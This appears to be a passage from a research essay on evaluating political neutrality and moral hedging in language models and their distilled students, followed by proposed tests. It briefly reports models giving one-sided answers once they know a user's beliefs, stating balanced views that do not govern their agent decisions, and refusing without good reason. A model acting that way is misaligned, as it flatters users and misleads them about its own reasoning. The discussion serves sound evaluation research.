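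OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a different standard. It uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political positions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model checks each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than another without being asked to, and refusing without good reason. A good answer therefore attributes opinions to other people and covers the legitimate ones evenly. A balanced summary of the abortion debate would score well whichever side the model would choose if it had to, but stating that choice as its own view would count as a fault. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones.

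Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, instead judge an answer's neutrality by how much people on each side approve of it. Their ideal answer wins as much approval as possible while being equally acceptable to both sides. They criticise developers' tests as proprietary and opaque, although Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated responses to questions on 20 disputed issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's default answers had average approval of 0.72 from the more liberal side and 0.60 from the more conservative side. When the researchers told it to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement, approval was 0.69 and 0.68 respectively.

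Some participants disliked the balance itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But on average, approval was less than 10 points lower for the fixed format than for an answer that agreed with the reader. A student could learn such a format from very few examples.

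These tests also affect what teachers can pass on. If every teacher has learnt to give balanced answers, their essays on euthanasia may look much the same even if they would give different verdicts when forced to choose. A student trained only on the essays would see little of that disagreement. Madur's five models, when forced to choose, gave different verdicts on 21 of 100 scenarios. Some differences survive in open-ended text, though. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's stood out on migration, crime and gender.

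### Hedging as a style

Experiments with factual questions show that a model's confident wording can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. The prompts included examples with phrases such as "I think" and "I am 100% sure", and the models had to use a similar phrase in each answer. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, but about 15% of its most confident answers were wrong.

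The models' expressed confidence depended heavily on the language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak confidence, while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong confidence, even though its accuracy was almost the same (77% and 76%). The difference matches how speakers of the two languages usually express certainty, so much of the hedging must have come from conventions in the training text. The prompts may have exaggerated the effect, because half the examples were confident and half uncertain regardless of the question, and newer models may do better. Still, a model can evidently pick up people's hedging habits without learning when it is likely to be wrong.

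A student could learn hedging about values in the same way. If its teachers write "this is a deeply personal question" whenever euthanasia comes up, the student can learn to associate the phrase with the topic. It would then use the phrase even for questions its teachers agree on, such as whether a doctor may kill a healthy patient who wants to live. Kaleido's designers tested for this kind of false balance with 20 extreme situations, ten clearly bad and ten clearly good. The system produced no reasons in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones. The researchers rightly call this limited evidence.

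Hedging may also disappear when users state an opinion, which is when it is most needed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' responses with claims people made in real discussions, and finds that the responses cover fewer of those claims when the models have information about the user's beliefs. A student could therefore give balanced answers to neutral test questions but one-sided answers to users who state an opinion.

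A student may also list views that have no influence on what it does. Kaleido computes its verdict with a formula, so anyone can see how much each consideration contributed and set its weight to zero. An ordinary language model has no such formula linking the views it states to the decisions it makes. It might explain both sides of a dispute over which patient should get a kidney and then, when working as an agent, choose the younger patient every time.

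### Telling copied doubt from real doubt

The simplest check is to force a choice. Suppose two students learn from the split panel, and both write the same balanced paragraph about whether the act is permissible. A researcher asks each for a one-word verdict 100 times at a temperature of 1. One answers "permissible" 59 times and the other 99 times. The first has kept the panel's spread of verdicts, and the second has collapsed it. The second student's paragraph may still be accurate, since a person with firm views can also describe the other side fairly. The student can describe the disagreement among other people, but its own verdicts barely reflect it. That is enough for a user who wants to understand the debate, but not if the user lets the student decide.

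Earlier experiments showed that answers to two-way forced choices can change with the form of the question, so a researcher should also reverse the order of the options and try a graded scale. Refusals should be counted separately, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is undecided. Giving models tasks instead of asking for their opinions can help when they refuse. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) used writing tasks to map which political views 28 models would express, stay neutral on or reject. The range varied considerably, with DeepSeek models among the most restrictive and Gemini models the most expansive. The same method could show whether a student can still argue each teacher's position.

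Sampling many full answers to the same question tests the text that the student writes. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* has a language model label each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". If 100 answers to an open question are all "both" and make the same two arguments, the student has probably learnt a template. If 59 are "yes" and 41 are "no", the student has kept the disagreement, but between answers rather than within them. People need to check these labels, because *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models systematically count too many viewpoints and misread concessions in this kind of text. For example, "although it respects autonomy, it is wrong" takes a side, but a model might label it "both".

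Neither check shows whether the student hedges on the right questions. To find that out, a researcher has to compare its hedging with its teachers' disagreement question by question. Suppose the teachers split on 50 questions and agree on another 50. A student that hedges on 45 of the first group and 5 of the second has learnt something about where the teachers disagree. One that hedges on 25 of each has the same overall rate but has learnt nothing about where they disagree. The test must include questions on which the teachers agree, because otherwise a student that hedges on every question would look best.

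The student could still pass by recognising sensitive topics. To rule this out, the two groups of questions should cover the same subjects. For example, the teachers might disagree about whether a doctor may help a competent adult to die, but all condemn a doctor who kills a patient against their will. A student that tracks disagreement will hedge only on the first question. The questions should also be absent from the distillation data, or the student may have memorised which ones came with a balanced answer.

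The result also depends on which property of the teachers the researcher compares with the student, because how much teachers hedge can differ from how much their verdicts disagree. Measuring the two separately would show which one the student has learnt. If the student's hedging follows the teachers' hedging but is unrelated to how their verdicts divide, it has copied their style.

A student could pass this comparison and still get the proportions wrong, for instance by presenting a nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split in the same balanced terms. The researcher could ask it to estimate how many of ten models would call each act permissible, then compare the estimates with the teachers' verdicts. Accurate estimates would show that the student can predict how its teachers split, even if its own verdict never changes.
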